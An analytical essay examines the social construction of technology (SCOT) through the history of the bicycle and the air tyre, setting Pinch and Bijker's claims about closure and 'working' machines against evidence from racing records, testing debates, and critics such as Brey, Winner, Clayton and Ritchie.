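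Pinch and Bijker identify three groups who opposed the air tyre. The first is the engineers, most of whom, they say, saw it as "a theoretical and practical monstrosity". The reviewer of the 1890 exhibition had not ridden on air tyres. He reported that they were said to make cobbles feel like the smoothest asphalt, but he expected trouble in keeping them inflated, since "Air under pressure is a troublesome thing to deal with". He had also heard from users that the tyres slipped on muddy roads. Rear-driving safeties already tended to slide sideways, so he thought air tyres were out of the question for them. He added that the tyres' ugliness alone would keep them from general use.

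The general public also found the air tyre ugly. The bicycle historian John Woodforde describes messenger boys and factory women laughing at the "sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists, who rode high-wheelers, did not accept that vibration was a problem, so they had no interest in a cure for it.

Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed when it first appeared at the track, but stopped when it outpaced all its rivals. Race officials soon had to give riders on high-wheelers a considerable head start against anyone on a low bicycle with air tyres. Before long, no serious racer would compete on anything else.

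Pinch and Bijker conclude that two of the three groups had reached closure without being persuaded that the air tyre was a good cure for vibration. These groups had come to see it as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. The table shows what they explain and what they leave open for each group, including the riders of low bicycles, who wanted less vibration from the start.

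| Group | First view of the air tyre | What changed, according to Pinch and Bijker | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riders of low bicycles | A cure for vibration | Nothing needed to change | How many preferred it to springs before the races |
| Sporting cyclists | A cure for a problem they did not have | It won races | How much of the speed came from the tyre |
| General public | Ugly and comical | Astonishment at its speed | Why speed mattered to people who did not race |
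| Engineers | Likely to slip and lose air | No account given | How they came to accept it |

The explanation is most convincing for the sporting cyclists, who cared about speed and took up the air tyre because it made them faster. But speed was not a new problem for them, since it was the reason they had wanted large front wheels. On the race track they learned only that the tyre solved a problem they already had. Rosen instead says that the air tyre defined a new problem for racing cyclists, which is hard to reconcile with the growth of the high-wheeler. The term "redefinition" fits the change in how these riders saw the tyre better than it fits any change in the riders themselves.

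Vibration and speed are also physically connected. When a hard tyre hits a bump, it throws the bicycle and rider upwards, which takes energy from the bicycle's forward motion that the rider's legs have to restore. A soft tyre gives way around the bump and loses less energy, so on a rough surface a tyre that shakes the rider less will often be faster. Dunlop's supporters and the racing men were therefore interested in two results of much the same mechanism, and the meanings they attached to the tyre were related. The racing men's interest in speed still explains why they adopted the tyre when they did, since they would not have bought it for comfort.

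The races also compared more than tyres. The handicappers gave high-wheelers a head start against low bicycles with air tyres, so the two machines differed in wheel size and drive as well. The low bicycle's rider sat nearer the ground, where he probably met less wind. Only a race between low bicycles that differed in nothing but their tyres would isolate the tyre's contribution. Some of the "rivals" that the air tyre outpaced may have been such bicycles, but Pinch and Bijker do not say. The makers of the 1892 Rudge Ordinary put an air tyre on a 56-inch wheel, so they at least thought it would help a high-wheeler too.

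The explanation is weaker for the public. Messenger boys laughed at the tyre because it looked like a sausage, and it still looked like one after winning a race. Perhaps people got used to it, admired what racing men rode, or saw so many that they stopped finding it funny. Any of these would count as closure, since the problem disappeared without being solved. But none of them requires the public to have seen the tyre as a way of going faster, and the only evidence that people changed their minds comes from the crowd at the track.

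Pinch and Bijker do not explain how the engineers came round to the air tyre, which they say "is another story, and need not be told here". That story would have been the hardest test of their theory, because the engineers are the closest thing in the case to Collins's core-set and because they objected to how the tyre performed. Winning races does not stop a tyre from leaking or from slipping on muddy roads. If makers cured these faults, part of the dispute ended because the tyre got better, which is close to the kind of explanation Pinch and Bijker wanted to avoid. If engineers gave in because customers wanted what the racers had, the dispute ended through buying power, as it did for the lamp manufacturers. Engineers may also have decided that the faults were tolerable. The article offers no way to choose between these accounts.

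The evidence for the engineers' original views is also indirect. Pinch and Bijker say that in principle a researcher would interview people during a dispute, as Pinch had done with Hill and his critics. For the tyre, they can only "imagine" that interviews with cycle engineers in 1890 would have revealed the disagreement, so they quote Dunlop's patent and the review in *The Engineer* instead. Both were written before anyone knew the outcome, which is the main thing Collins wanted from interviews, and they show two incompatible views of the same tyre. But one inventor and one reviewer cannot show what "most of the engineers" thought.

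Pinch and Bijker accept that this ending was not inevitable. They point out that someone could have denied that speed was the most important quality in a bicycle, or that track races were a proper test of speed. Their account would be stronger if they could name a group that rejected the race results and say what happened to that group.

### Settled designs that opened again

In 1984 Pinch and Bijker wrote as if closure were final. Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, conceded that this notion had been "a little too rigid". New problems can appear after a design has settled, and groups can start to disagree about it again. Rival designs can also survive closure, as propeller planes have alongside jets. Kline and Pinch looked for renewed disagreement among farm families in the United States, who began to encounter cars in the early 1900s.

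Many farmers at first called the car the "devil wagon". It frightened horses, killed chickens and brought rich strangers from the city. Some farmers strung ropes or barbed wire across roads, and in 1909 a group near Sacramento dug ditches that trapped thirteen cars. Kline and Pinch suggest that if this resistance had succeeded, the car might have remained a vehicle for short trips in cities, with railways still serving the countryside, though this is highly speculative. The resistance faded as makers offered cheaper cars, such as the Ford Model T of 1908, which sat high enough off the ground to cope with country roads. By 1920, 30 per cent of farm households owned a car, against 24 per cent of other households. Closure came partly because manufacturers actually solved the farmers' problems.

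Meanwhile, some farm men were using cars for work unrelated to travel. In 1903 a Kansas farmer, George Schmidt, advised readers of the *Rural New Yorker* to block up the rear axle and run a belt from one wheel to a corn sheller, saw or pump. Others ran hay balers, cider presses and washing machines. In 1915 one man in Maine used his car for so many jobs that the tax assessors could not decide whether it was a pleasure vehicle or farm machinery. The practice was fairly common. In oral history interviews in New York State, seven of twenty-three farm families recalled that they or their neighbours had used a car as a hay rake, a pickup truck or a source of power.

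Manufacturers mostly disliked this. When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven of them about it in 1906, six firmly opposed it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gears that let the two driven wheels turn at different speeds in a bend. Those gears have to run constantly if one wheel drives a belt while the other stands still. The journal advised its readers to buy a stationary engine instead, but by 1919 it was recommending kits that took power safely from the crankshaft or rear axle. Ford, by contrast, published stories of farmers who sawed wood and ploughed with the Model T, and advertised it as the "universal car".

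Kline and Pinch describe these farmers as reopening the "black box" of a settled design. Their own dates make this doubtful, because they say that the basic design, a large car with its engine at the front driving the rear wheels, had settled by 1909, six years after Schmidt's letter. Farmers like him had never agreed that a car was only for transport, so they had little to reopen. The layout also survived their experiments. The makers responded mostly with additions to the car, such as the kits and removable rear seats, and trucks and tractors later took over much of the farm work. Manufacturers can settle on a design while people go on finding new uses for it, such as driving a saw, which needs only a turning wheel.

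The mountain bike is a closer test because it descends from the safety bicycle. Rosen argues that its constantly changing design challenges the idea that the safety bicycle is stable. Compared with a road bicycle, a mountain bike has smaller wheels, fatter tyres, flat handlebars, stronger brakes and different frame angles. But it still has low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond frame and air tyres, which are all the features on Pinch and Bijker's list for 1898. The riders who reopened the design changed only features that are not on that list. Whether closure has lasted therefore depends on how detailed the description of the bicycle is, and anyone measuring stabilization should specify which features people take for granted.

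Rosen finds closure again at the more detailed level. By about 1989 most makers had settled on a frame between the long Californian design and a road racer, with a wheelbase of 41 or 42 inches and a steering tube at about 71 degrees, which could be ridden both uphill and downhill. Makers then began to offer "proportional geometry", in which the angles vary with the size of the frame. Rosen treats this as closure by redefinition, since a question about where people ride had become one about the rider's body. A designer told him that the angles had nothing to do with performance, and Rosen concluded that the industry had dismissed the original question entirely. The 1992 brochures he quotes do not support so strong a conclusion. Schwinn was still selling different angles for different uses, so makers had added the question about the rider's body without dropping the one about where people ride.

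His better example is the use of mountain bikes in cities, where people ride most of them. Cyclists had ridden in cities for a century without complaining that their bicycles were too delicate. Once sturdy bicycles were on sale, potholes became a reason to buy one. Like the air tyre, the mountain bike was built for one purpose and sold widely because it suited another, but this time buyers seem not to have recognised the problem beforehand.

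Rosen's account of a bicycle built in 1953 supports Pinch and Bijker's main argument better than anything in their own article. John Finley Scott, who later joined the Californian riders, gave it knobbly tyres, derailleur gears and upright handlebars. It closely resembled the machines they raced in the 1970s, but it had no effect on the industry. Since a similar design later started a boom, the design alone cannot explain the boom. Rosen credits the meanings that riders attached to the later machines, especially nostalgia for the bicycles of their childhood. But Scott's bicycle was a single homemade machine that no firm was trying to sell, and supply mattered too. Schwinn's first attempt at a mountain bike failed, and mass production took off only after the component makers Shimano and SunTour introduced complete sets of mountain bike parts in 1982.

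Rosen expected that the mountain bike's design would never settle permanently, because firms that compete through constant novelty have no reason to let it. Meanings can also shift while a design stays much the same. *Up the Vélorution* (Rosen, 2002) follows the bicycle from a plaything of the aristocracy to the main transport of working people. As cars spread, it became sports equipment or a child's toy, and since the 1980s it has partly recovered as a means of transport. For much of that time the ordinary road bicycle kept its four basic features, which is awkward for a theory that explains a machine's design by the meaning a group attaches to it.

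Once people have adopted a design, other things help hold it in place. Rosen describes how the rules of cycle sport uphold established designs associated with manufacturers, so inventors of unusual bicycles have to find ways round the sporting authorities. He also cites Langdon Winner's point that technical choices become fixed in "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". Klein and Kleinman summarise the SCOT position as claiming that whatever design emerges "could have been different". That may be true of the bicycle in 1885 and much less true fifty years later, when factories, repair shops and racing rules were all based on one kind of machine. Changing the design then costs money, but the Californians avoided most of that cost because they could use old Schwinn frames lying about in people's backyards.

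## What it means to say that a machine works

Once cyclists had taken up the safety bicycle and the air tyre, few of them doubted that both worked. Michael Mulkay doubted that sociologists could say much about this kind of agreement. He thought it rather easy to show that the social meaning of television varies with the setting. A family may value its set as company for a grandmother, while a publican values his for bringing in football supporters. He thought it much harder to show that what counts as a "working television set" varies in any significant way. If he was right, sociologists could explain what people do with machines but would have to leave the machines themselves to engineers. Pinch and Bijker quoted Mulkay's challenge in 1984 and offered the bicycle as their answer.

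Mulkay hesitated partly because he knew of very few studies of how people construct the technical side of a machine. Pinch and Bijker replied that such studies had begun to appear. By their account, Michel Callon found that almost everything about the electric vehicle in France between 1960 and 1975 was negotiable, including what was certain and who counted as a scientist. Lazonick had traced parts of the development of the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, to relations between employers and workers. These studies support Pinch and Bijker, but showing that people negotiated who counted as a scientist does not by itself show that they negotiated whether a battery held its charge.

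Pinch and Bijker argue that people's different views of the high-wheeler led makers to build two different lines of bicycle. They call such differences "radical" because they involve the content of the machine as well as its use.

That answers a slightly different question from the one Mulkay asked. The sporting man and his grandfather could have agreed on everything the high-wheeler did, including how fast it went and how it threw its rider when the wheel hit a stone. They disagreed about whether the speed was worth the falls. The former rider whom Pinch and Bijker quote had loved the machine and still called it dangerous. Similarly, people who refuse to drive a racing car usually still think that the car works.

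A television is a better test of Mulkay's point. In June 2009, full-power stations in the United States stopped sending analogue signals, as Congress had required. An old set without a converter box showed programmes one day and static the next, although nothing inside it had changed. So whether a set works depends on its setting and on political decisions, which is more than Mulkay seems to allow. But the setting here consisted of transmitters and signals, and no agreement among the owners would have brought the picture back. Pinch and Bijker needed a case in which a group's interpretation determined whether the machine worked.

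### Two meanings of success

Pinch and Bijker state their rule in terms from the philosophy of science. A machine's success should be the *explanandum* (the thing to be explained), not the *explanans* (the thing that does the explaining). The rule is easy to accept if "success" means that people adopted the machine, since it would then be circular to say that the air tyre spread because it was a success.

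"Success" can mean that a machine does well commercially or that it does what its builders intended. Pinch and Bijker use the word in both senses. They mean commercial success when they discuss Bakelite. But when they complain that Mulkay left the success of technology unexplained, they mean performance, because they are discussing devices that work even though engineers built them on a false theory.

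A machine's adoption and its performance need different explanations. If a historian writes that the air tyre spread because it rolled faster than solid rubber, she names a cause that anyone with both kinds of tyre can check and might find to be false. Her explanation is not circular. Pinch and Bijker's rule that success must be explained, and cannot serve as the explanation, excludes hers only if "success" covers performance as well as adoption, and they give no argument for extending it that far.

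Bakelite had the same properties in 1909 as it did ten years later, yet the trade took little notice of it until sellers dumped their war stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients. The resin sets permanently when moulded under heat and pressure, does not melt afterwards, and insulates against electricity. Because these properties did not change, they cannot by themselves explain why the trade took it up. The stocks presumably existed because explosives makers had used phenol to produce picric acid. Pinch and Bijker mock the older histories with a parody of Pope's epitaph for Newton, in which God says "let Baekeland be" and "all was plastics!"

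The joke is a fair criticism of histories that explain Bakelite's success only by its properties. Those properties still mattered. Cheap phenol explains the timing of that success, but a historian can't explain why manufacturers wanted the resin at all without mentioning what it does.

It is also unclear whether the fall in price was a social cause of the kind SCOT looks for. Manufacturers might have admired Bakelite all along but found it too expensive, in which case its meaning never changed. The trade's early indifference, as Pinch and Bijker describe it, suggests that opinions did change. To settle this, a researcher would need to know whether moulders writing before 1918 complained about Bakelite's qualities or its cost. A moulder competing with makers of celluloid goods may not have separated the two, since a material he could not afford did not work for his purposes.

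### What a test stands in for

People often learn whether a machine works from a test. In *Put to the Test*, Marres and Stark (2020) credit Pinch with a 1993 comparison that organised much of the earlier research on testing: tests are to technology as experiments are to science. If the comparison holds, the findings of Collins and others about experiments should also apply to tests, including that a result seldom forces everyone to agree.

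Most tests of a machine stand in for its ordinary use. Pinch and Bijker treat bicycle races as a form of testing, and compare the difference between track and road to the difference between a Formula One car and a family saloon. A cyclist who saw the air tyre's race wins as a reason to buy one had to accept that the track was enough like his own road.

Races on a track were an imperfect test of how the air tyre would perform on the road. A soft tyre loses less energy on bumps, and a track is smoother than cobbles, so the air tyre probably had a larger advantage on a bad road than it had in the races. It also slipped on muddy roads, which a race on a dry track could not show. Cyclists could discover both by riding on ordinary roads, so although the likeness between track and road was a matter of judgement, evidence could improve that judgement.

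Donald MacKenzie's 1989 article "From Kwajalein to Armageddon?" examines a harder case, the tests in which the United States fired intercontinental missiles from California at the Marshall Islands in the Pacific. According to Marres and Stark, MacKenzie argued that most people accept the results of such tests as fact, and that neither logic nor reality is enough to explain why. He drew on the philosopher Pierre Duhem, who held that scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they always rely on other assumptions that could be wrong instead. MacKenzie therefore thought that test results can always be challenged, and that the conventions of accredited experts explain why people mostly don't challenge them.

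A hypothetical example from missile testing shows how much can depend on such a convention. Missile engineers express accuracy as the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. Suppose that test flights over the Pacific give a radius of 200 metres, with the misses scattered evenly around the target in a bell-curve pattern. In a war the missiles would fly north over the Arctic, and errors in the map of the Earth's gravity along that route could shift every warhead in the same direction. A shift of 300 metres, which the Pacific tests would not reveal, would reduce the share of warheads landing within 200 metres of the target from a half to about a sixth.

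These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the experts' agreement determines which accuracy figure the generals use without affecting where a warhead lands. The only complete test of a missile's accuracy would be a nuclear war, so in practice people have little besides the experts' agreement to rely on.

Collins found a harder problem in the dispute over gravitational waves. An experimenter cannot tell whether a detector works without knowing whether there are waves for it to detect, and needs a working detector to find that out. Weber's critics could therefore attribute his detections to faulty apparatus, and he could attribute their failure to detect waves to faults in theirs. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. Physicists can partly escape it by feeding the detector a known signal, as a cook checks a thermometer in boiling water. But a determined opponent can object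 that real waves might differ from that signal, so the argument returns to whether the test is similar enough to the real case.

The regress delayed agreement for decades but did not prevent it. In 2015 the two LIGO observatories in the United States, about 3,000 kilometres apart, recorded nearly the same waveform within a few milliseconds of each other. The waveform matched what general relativity predicts for two merging black holes, and physicists accepted the detection fairly quickly. A historian following Collins would still ask why they trusted the instruments. Part of the answer is surely that two distant machines rarely produce the same complicated signal at almost the same moment by accident.

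These cases differ in how easily someone can compare the test with the real thing. A cyclist could do it in an afternoon. The missile engineers could not, and physicists in Weber's time had no agreed detection of a gravitational wave to compare against. Convention can matter most where this comparison is hardest. This conclusion is weaker than MacKenzie's, since he treats every test as open to challenge, but it explains why some challenges end within a season and others last for a generation.

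Marres and Stark criticise the older research on different grounds. MacKenzie tried to explain why people do not challenge tests. Marres and Stark reply that people now openly doubt experts, so explaining trust can no longer be the sociologist's main job. They also object that he located the social side of testing in agreements among specialists. His article opens by describing the people of Kwajalein, whom the Pentagon had moved to a crowded speck of land without a reliable water supply, but they have no part in his theory. Marres and Stark would rather study the changes that a test starts than the questions it resolves.

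The air tyre fits their suggestion well. It earned its reputation in races against solid tyres, but that reputation led serious racers to give up solid tyres, so races no longer showed how the two compared. Anyone who later doubted the air tyre's reputation would have had to set up the comparison again.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that groups decide whether a machine works can mean several things. On the *purpose reading*, what counts as working depends on what people want a machine to do. On the *causal reading*, a machine spread or died out because particular groups accepted or rejected it. On the *constitutive reading*, there is no fact about whether a machine works beyond what the groups accept. Each reading could be true without the one after it, and writers on technology can easily slide from a weaker reading to a stronger one.

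The purpose reading becomes clearer if "works" is treated as short for "works for some purpose, under some conditions, to some standard". The air tyre worked for winning races on a dry track, but someone could agree with that and still deny, without contradiction, that it worked for riding to church along a muddy lane in November. The table gives the purposes, conditions and standards for the air tyre.

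| Purpose | Who cared about it | A way to check | What the 1984 article reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on a track | Sporting cyclists | Race it | It outpaced all its rivals |
| Less shaking | Riders of low bicycles | Ride over cobbles | Users said that it made cobbles feel smooth |
| Grip on mud | Engineers | Ride on a wet road | Users said that it slipped |
| Holding air | Engineers | Pump it up and wait | A reviewer predicted trouble |
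| Looking respectable | The general public | Ask people | They laughed at it |

In the first four rows, groups choose the question and the tyre's behaviour determines the answer. Pinch and Bijker therefore have a point against the view that a machine simply works or doesn't. Mulkay could accept all of this, because it leaves engineers to answer each question.

The bottom row is different, because there the constitutive reading is correct. A tyre looks ridiculous if enough people find it ridiculous, and there is no further fact to discover. Groups also set standards, such as how often a tyre may go flat before a rider calls it useless. A reviewer and a racing man could agree that a tyre goes flat once a week and disagree about whether that is acceptable.

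Evidence for the causal reading has to come from comparisons. Ideally, a historian would compare sales of the same tyre in two towns, one with many racing cyclists and one with none. John Finley Scott's 1953 bicycle comes close to providing such a comparison for the mountain bike, since it had no effect on the industry but a similar machine started a boom in a later decade. There is no such comparison for the air tyre. Sporting cyclists would have had no reason to change their minds about the tyre if it had not been fast, and if there had been no sporting cyclists, it would have had to win buyers by its comfort, as Dunlop intended, perhaps more slowly. Both the tyre's performance and the riders' interests were causes, but the surviving evidence does not show what would have happened if either had been missing.

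Acceptance can have effects of its own, even when it rests on a mistake. Marres and Stark mention that the British Home Office revoked the visas of tens of thousands of students after the company that ran an English test accused them of cheating, based on a spurious analysis. Students who were wrongly accused lost their visas, though the accusation did not change how well they spoke English. A historian needs to know what officials believed to explain who had to leave the country, but would have to find out what happened in the examination room to explain who had cheated.

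The constitutive reading is the boldest, and there is some dispute about who holds it. The philosopher Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, classes SCOT as what he calls strong social constructivism. According to Brey, strong constructivists hold that a technology has no fixed, objective properties, even in the way it works. They attribute no "properties", "powers" or "effects" to technologies themselves, and they explain a machine's final form entirely by social causes. In 1984, Pinch and Bijker made the somewhat weaker claim that groups differ over the content of a machine, and that closure depends on whether groups see a problem as solved.

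The constitutive reading has trouble explaining the spectators who laughed at the air tyre until it won. If whether the tyre worked depended only on what groups accepted, there would have been nothing to surprise them. Pinch and Bijker write that "the high speed achieved" soon silenced the laughter. That makes the tyre's performance a cause of people's change of mind, which a strict reading of their method should not allow.

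A constructivist could replace the claim that the tyre was fast with the claim that the spectators came to believe it was. But this doesn't explain why a whole crowd of scoffers changed their minds on the same afternoon, and the obvious explanation is that the bicycle with the tyre finished first.

Pinch and Bijker report who won the races but give no times, so their account includes no measured speed for the air tyre. The tyre's effect would not have been difficult to measure. A bicycle that rolls to a stop on level ground covers about *v*²/(2*cg*), where *v* is its starting speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *c* is the tyres' coefficient of rolling resistance. This leaves out air resistance, which matters little at low speed. Starting at 2 metres a second, a bicycle with a *c* of 0.02 rolls about 10 metres, and one with a *c* of 0.01 rolls about 20. An engineer who detested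 the air tyre and a salesman who had invested in it would have measured nearly the same distance. Groups decided whether rolling resistance mattered to them, but their opinions could not change how far the bicycle rolled.

Acceptance and performance differed even more sharply in a more recent case. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Regulators approved the cars, and buyers believed they were clean. Every group concerned had reached something like closure, except the people at the company who knew about the software. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed, which researchers discovered by driving them with instruments attached to the exhaust. If working meant only being accepted, we would have to say that the cars were clean until the researchers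 published their results.

Defenders of the constitutive reading may answer that the researchers were just one more group with its own instruments and standards. That is true, and other people had to decide to trust them. But this concerns how people come to know what a car emits, and the gas was leaving the exhaust before anyone had an opinion about it. Marres and Stark begin their essay with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that whatever exists is "subject to tests imposed upon it by surroundings", which fits this case, although they use it for other ends.

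### Relativism as a rule of method

Critics often accuse constructivists of relativism, roughly the view that no group's verdict on a machine is better than any other's. Brey attributes a more limited position to them, which he calls methodological relativism. A researcher who adopts it reports what engineers and racing men believed about the tyre without saying who was right. The researcher must not judge whether a machine operates, how efficient it is, what it is really for or whether it was an improvement, and cannot cite its actual properties to explain why it sold.

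Brey reports two arguments for the rule. The first is that researchers have no independent access to the world, so they cannot judge between the groups. The second assumes that the world plays little or no part in settling disputes, so researchers lose nothing by leaving it out.

The first argument would also rule out knowledge of what people believed. A historian has no direct access to the beliefs of Victorian cyclists either, and infers them from patents, advertisements and letters to magazines. If such evidence can establish what an engineer thought of a tyre in 1890, it should also be able to establish whether the tyre leaked. Followers of actor-network theory, a rival approach founded by Callon and Bruno Latour, make the related objection that strong constructivists include social causes in their explanations but exclude natural and technical ones. Actor-network theorists admit both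 on equal terms, so their account of the French electric car could include the behaviour of its batteries as well as the plans of its backers.

The second argument is an empirical claim, but the rule makes it impossible to test. A historian who never asks whether the air tyre was faster will never find that its speed mattered, so she will always conclude that the causes were social, however the tyre performed in races.

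SCOT's defenders have a good reply, though adopting it means giving something up. They can say that the rule is a research tool, not a theory of what exists. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, an outline based on Bijker's 1995 book, presents the approach this way, as three research steps that begin with the groups' own views of the machine. A historian who knows that the safety bicycle won will tend to overestimate its virtues, and temporarily setting that knowledge aside protects her from this bias. Doctors do something similar in a drug trial when they assess patients without knowing who received the drug.

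Doctors in a blind trial find out at the end who took what, because otherwise they would learn nothing about the drug. A historian who uses symmetry as a precaution can likewise examine the tyre's properties after studying the social groups. If she never does, her study cannot count as evidence that those properties made no difference. Defending symmetry as a precaution therefore protects the method by giving up the constitutive reading, and it leaves the causal reading to be settled case by case.

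Brey describes a milder kind of constructivism that needs no such defence. Its followers, who he says include MacKenzie, study how social factors shape machines without denying that other factors do too. They accept that machines have properties and effects, though usually only relative to a particular social setting. This is close to the purpose reading, and the air tyre case is consistent with it. It is also less surprising than what Pinch and Bijker seemed to promise. A traditional historian might say she had always believed it, but she would still have to explain why her book on plastics began with the chemistry of Bakelite and skipped ten years in which few people cared about the material.

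Langdon Winner's objections go beyond relativism. In a 1991 article, he claimed that constructivists had opened the "black box" of technology and found it empty. Brey identifies four complaints in the article: constructivists neglect the consequences of technical choices, overlook people whom a technology affects but who had no part in making it, miss both deeper cultural causes and technology's own properties, and refuse to make moral or political judgements. Brey thinks only the third casts doubt on whether constructivists can explain technical change. He says the others show that constructivists chose a narrow subject, which they are entitled to do, and that some of them had begun to study consequences since Winner wrote.

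Brey's distinction is reasonable for a study of how a design came about, but it is harder to maintain when the question is whether a machine works, because the people who live with the consequences are sometimes the ones who can find a fault. The residents of a street full of diesel cars had no part in approving the engines, and by Brey's account a constructivist could properly leave them out, but the air they breathed was the best evidence available that the cars did not work as everyone had agreed they did.

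## How well the bicycle's history supports the argument

The bicycle has been SCOT's best-known case since 1984. In 1999 the cycling historian Nick Clayton, who edited *The Boneshaker*, the journal of Britain's Veteran-Cycle Club, attacked SCOT's account of its history. His paper, "Of Bicycles, Bijker, and Bunkum", opened a conference in Nijmegen. In the proceedings, *Cycle History 10*, Lessing, van der Plas and Ritchie called it a "devastatingly detailed" account of Bijker's historical inaccuracies and said they looked forward to his response.

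Clayton took the dispute to the journal *Technology and Culture* in 2002 with "SCOT: Does It Answer?", and Bijker and Pinch replied there with "SCOT Answers, Other Questions". *SCOT* (2005), an essay on the approach, lists that reply among several defences they had found it necessary to write. It also reports that other authors had by then cited their work more than 700 times, so a mistake about the bicycle could have spread widely.

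A wrong date or a misidentified machine damages the theory only where the argument depends on it. The two claims that matter most are that the air tyre won acceptance because racing changed what people thought it was for, and that the high-wheeler lasted as long as it did because of what it meant to sporting men. Historians can check both against race results and records of trade shows.

The fullest source for those is the cycling historian Andrew Ritchie, in *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, a doctoral thesis on the sport between 1867 and 1903. Ritchie was one of the editors who praised Clayton's paper, and he thanks Clayton for reading his own text, so his verdict on Bijker is hardly independent. Still, he calls SCOT helpful and borrows its idea of relevant social groups. His main complaint is that Bijker's 1995 book underrates sport. Bijker treats the high-wheeler as a kind of detour in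 the bicycle's development, but Ritchie thinks it makes perfect sense as a racing machine.

The complaint is rather unfair to the 1984 article, in which young sporting men's wish for speed drives half the story. But Ritchie's evidence does expose a weakness in how the article divides people into groups. John Keen was both a bicycle manufacturer and the leading English professional racer, and he boasted in his 1874 catalogue that he had won the championship of the world on one of his own machines. In his case, riders did not have to influence a separate maker, because he was both.

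### The first races on air tyres

Pinch and Bijker mention a race at which the crowd laughed at the air tyre until it outpaced all its rivals. Ritchie dates the first documented appearance of air tyres at a race to 18 May 1889, at a college sports day in Belfast. The rider, W. Hume, rode a 23-pound safety bicycle built by a local firm, Edlin. He raced against three brothers from an athletic Dublin family, Alfred, Willie and Harvey du Cros. The table lists that meeting and those that followed over the next few months.

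| Date in 1889 | Meeting | Rider on air tyres | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Queen's College, Belfast | Hume, on a safety | Three du Cros brothers, on high-wheelers with solid tyres | Hume won all four of his races |
| 1 June | Five-mile Championship of Ireland | Hume | Arthur du Cros, on a safety with solid tyres | Du Cros won and Hume came second |
| 20 July | Liverpool Police Sports | Hume | Handicap fields | Hume won over one mile and three miles |
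| 5 September | Cork | Arthur du Cros | Not recorded | Du Cros won all four of his races |

The Belfast result is weak evidence about tyres, because Hume's bicycle also differed from the others in its wheels and drive. The Irish championship two weeks later is a better comparison, because it set a safety against a safety, and the solid tyre won. Pinch and Bijker leave this race out.

A rough calculation shows how surprising that result is. Suppose a rider and bicycle weigh 85 kg together, and the rider sits fairly upright and holds 30 km/h on solid tyres with a coefficient of rolling resistance of 0.02. He needs about 310 watts, of which roughly 140 go to rolling resistance and the rest to air resistance. If an air tyre halves the coefficient, he rides at about 33 km/h with the same effort and finishes five miles a minute and a half sooner. Cutting the coefficient by only a tenth would still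 save him about twenty seconds. So either Arthur du Cros was much the stronger rider, or the two men rode a tactical race and sprinted at the end, or Dunlop's early tyre was not yet much faster than a good solid one. The last possibility is harder to square with the fact that du Cros then borrowed an air-tyred bicycle from Dunlop and won everything at Cork on it.

The coefficients in that sum are illustrative, because Ritchie's witnesses report victories but no measurements of resistance. A 1973 survey of bicycle technology in Scientific American credits the air tyre with keeping rolling resistance to a minimum, which is the accepted engineering view, but does not give the size of the gain in 1889.

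The witnesses also had a commercial reason to tell the story as a triumph. Arthur du Cros, who described the Belfast crowd's derision turning to "hysterical applause", was the son of Harvey du Cros senior, who chaired the first Dunlop company from its first board meeting that November. Richard Mecredy, editor of the *Irish Cyclist*, sat on the same board. In 1890 he won all four of the national safety championships run by the National Cyclists' Union (NCU), at distances from one mile to fifty, on Dunlop tyres. Still, the championships were public events with official results, and Hume told a similar story about Liverpool. The handicapper there said he would have given Hume a longer start if he had seen the machine beforehand, but changed his mind by the end of the day.

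W. J. Grew, who wrote a history of the cycle industry in 1921, gives better evidence about the tyre itself. He recalled that handicappers soon had to give riders on solid tyres a considerable start whenever someone entered on air tyres. His account compares tyres, whereas Pinch and Bijker's version of the handicap compares high-wheelers with low bicycles. Grew was writing three decades later, but his account fits a photograph in the *Irish Cyclist* of July 1890, which shows a race in Dublin with all the riders on air tyres.

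Later in the summer of 1889, according to Arthur du Cros, the organisers of a London race meeting banned air-tyred safeties because of their speed. If he is right, the ban is the kind of resistance Pinch and Bijker needed to find, because the organisers agreed that the tyre was fast but considered its success unfair. Their objection did not last, and Ritchie gives no more detail about who they were.

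### How long makers and riders took to change over

Racing men in Dublin had switched to air tyres in about a year. Other cyclists took longer, judging by the exhibits at the Stanley Show. H. H. Griffin, a journalist who catalogued the trade's products year after year, reported that every tyre at the 1889 show was solid and that the 1890 show included 20 air-tyred bicycles. At the first show of 1891, air tyres made up only 14 per cent, while cushion tyres, which were hollow but not inflated, made up 54 per cent. By that autumn air tyres had about 39 per cent and cushion tyres 32. In 1893 air tyres made up 85 per cent and solid tyres 1 per cent.

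These are the bicycles makers hoped to sell, and the proportions on the road must have changed more slowly. The Online Bicycle Museum lists a solid-tyred safety from as late as 1896 or 1897. By early 1891 anyone who read a cycling paper knew that air tyres won races, yet makers showed almost four bicycles with cushion tyres for each one with air tyres. A cushion tyre softened the ride a little and could not go flat. Ordinary buyers, or at least the makers guessing at their wishes, apparently still saw vibration as the problem and did not think the extra speed was worth the punctures.

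The high-wheeler disappeared over the same few years. Griffin counted only five at the show after 1891 and none after 1893. The NCU ran separate championships for high-wheelers and safeties from 1890 to 1892, and had dropped the high-wheeler races by 1893. Some riders tried to save the old machine by fitting air tyres to it. That may explain one puzzle about the late Rudge high-wheelers, since the museum's list includes an air-tyred 1891 Rudge made for trick riders, who had no use for a low bicycle.

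Judging by the races, sporting men stayed loyal to the high-wheeler for a while after low, geared safety bicycles could match its speed. Ritchie reports that safeties were already the fastest bicycles on the road by 1885, but that high-wheelers dominated the national track championships for the rest of the decade. In May 1891 the editor of the magazine *Cycling* called the high-wheeler a machine of the past, but still thought a race between high-wheelers was one of the prettiest contests a crowd could watch.

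So the high-wheeler did mean more to these men than speed. Their loyalty may also have been partly selfish. The same editor pointed out that a fast high-wheeler rider had to be tall, whereas a short man could do just as well on a safety. The champions of the 1880s had long legs, and gearing took away their advantage. Whatever the reason, their attachment to the high-wheeler delayed its decline by about five years. Ritchie argues that once the safety was in production, athletes were soon outnumbered by people who wanted a bicycle for transport or recreation and had never had any use for a high-wheeler.

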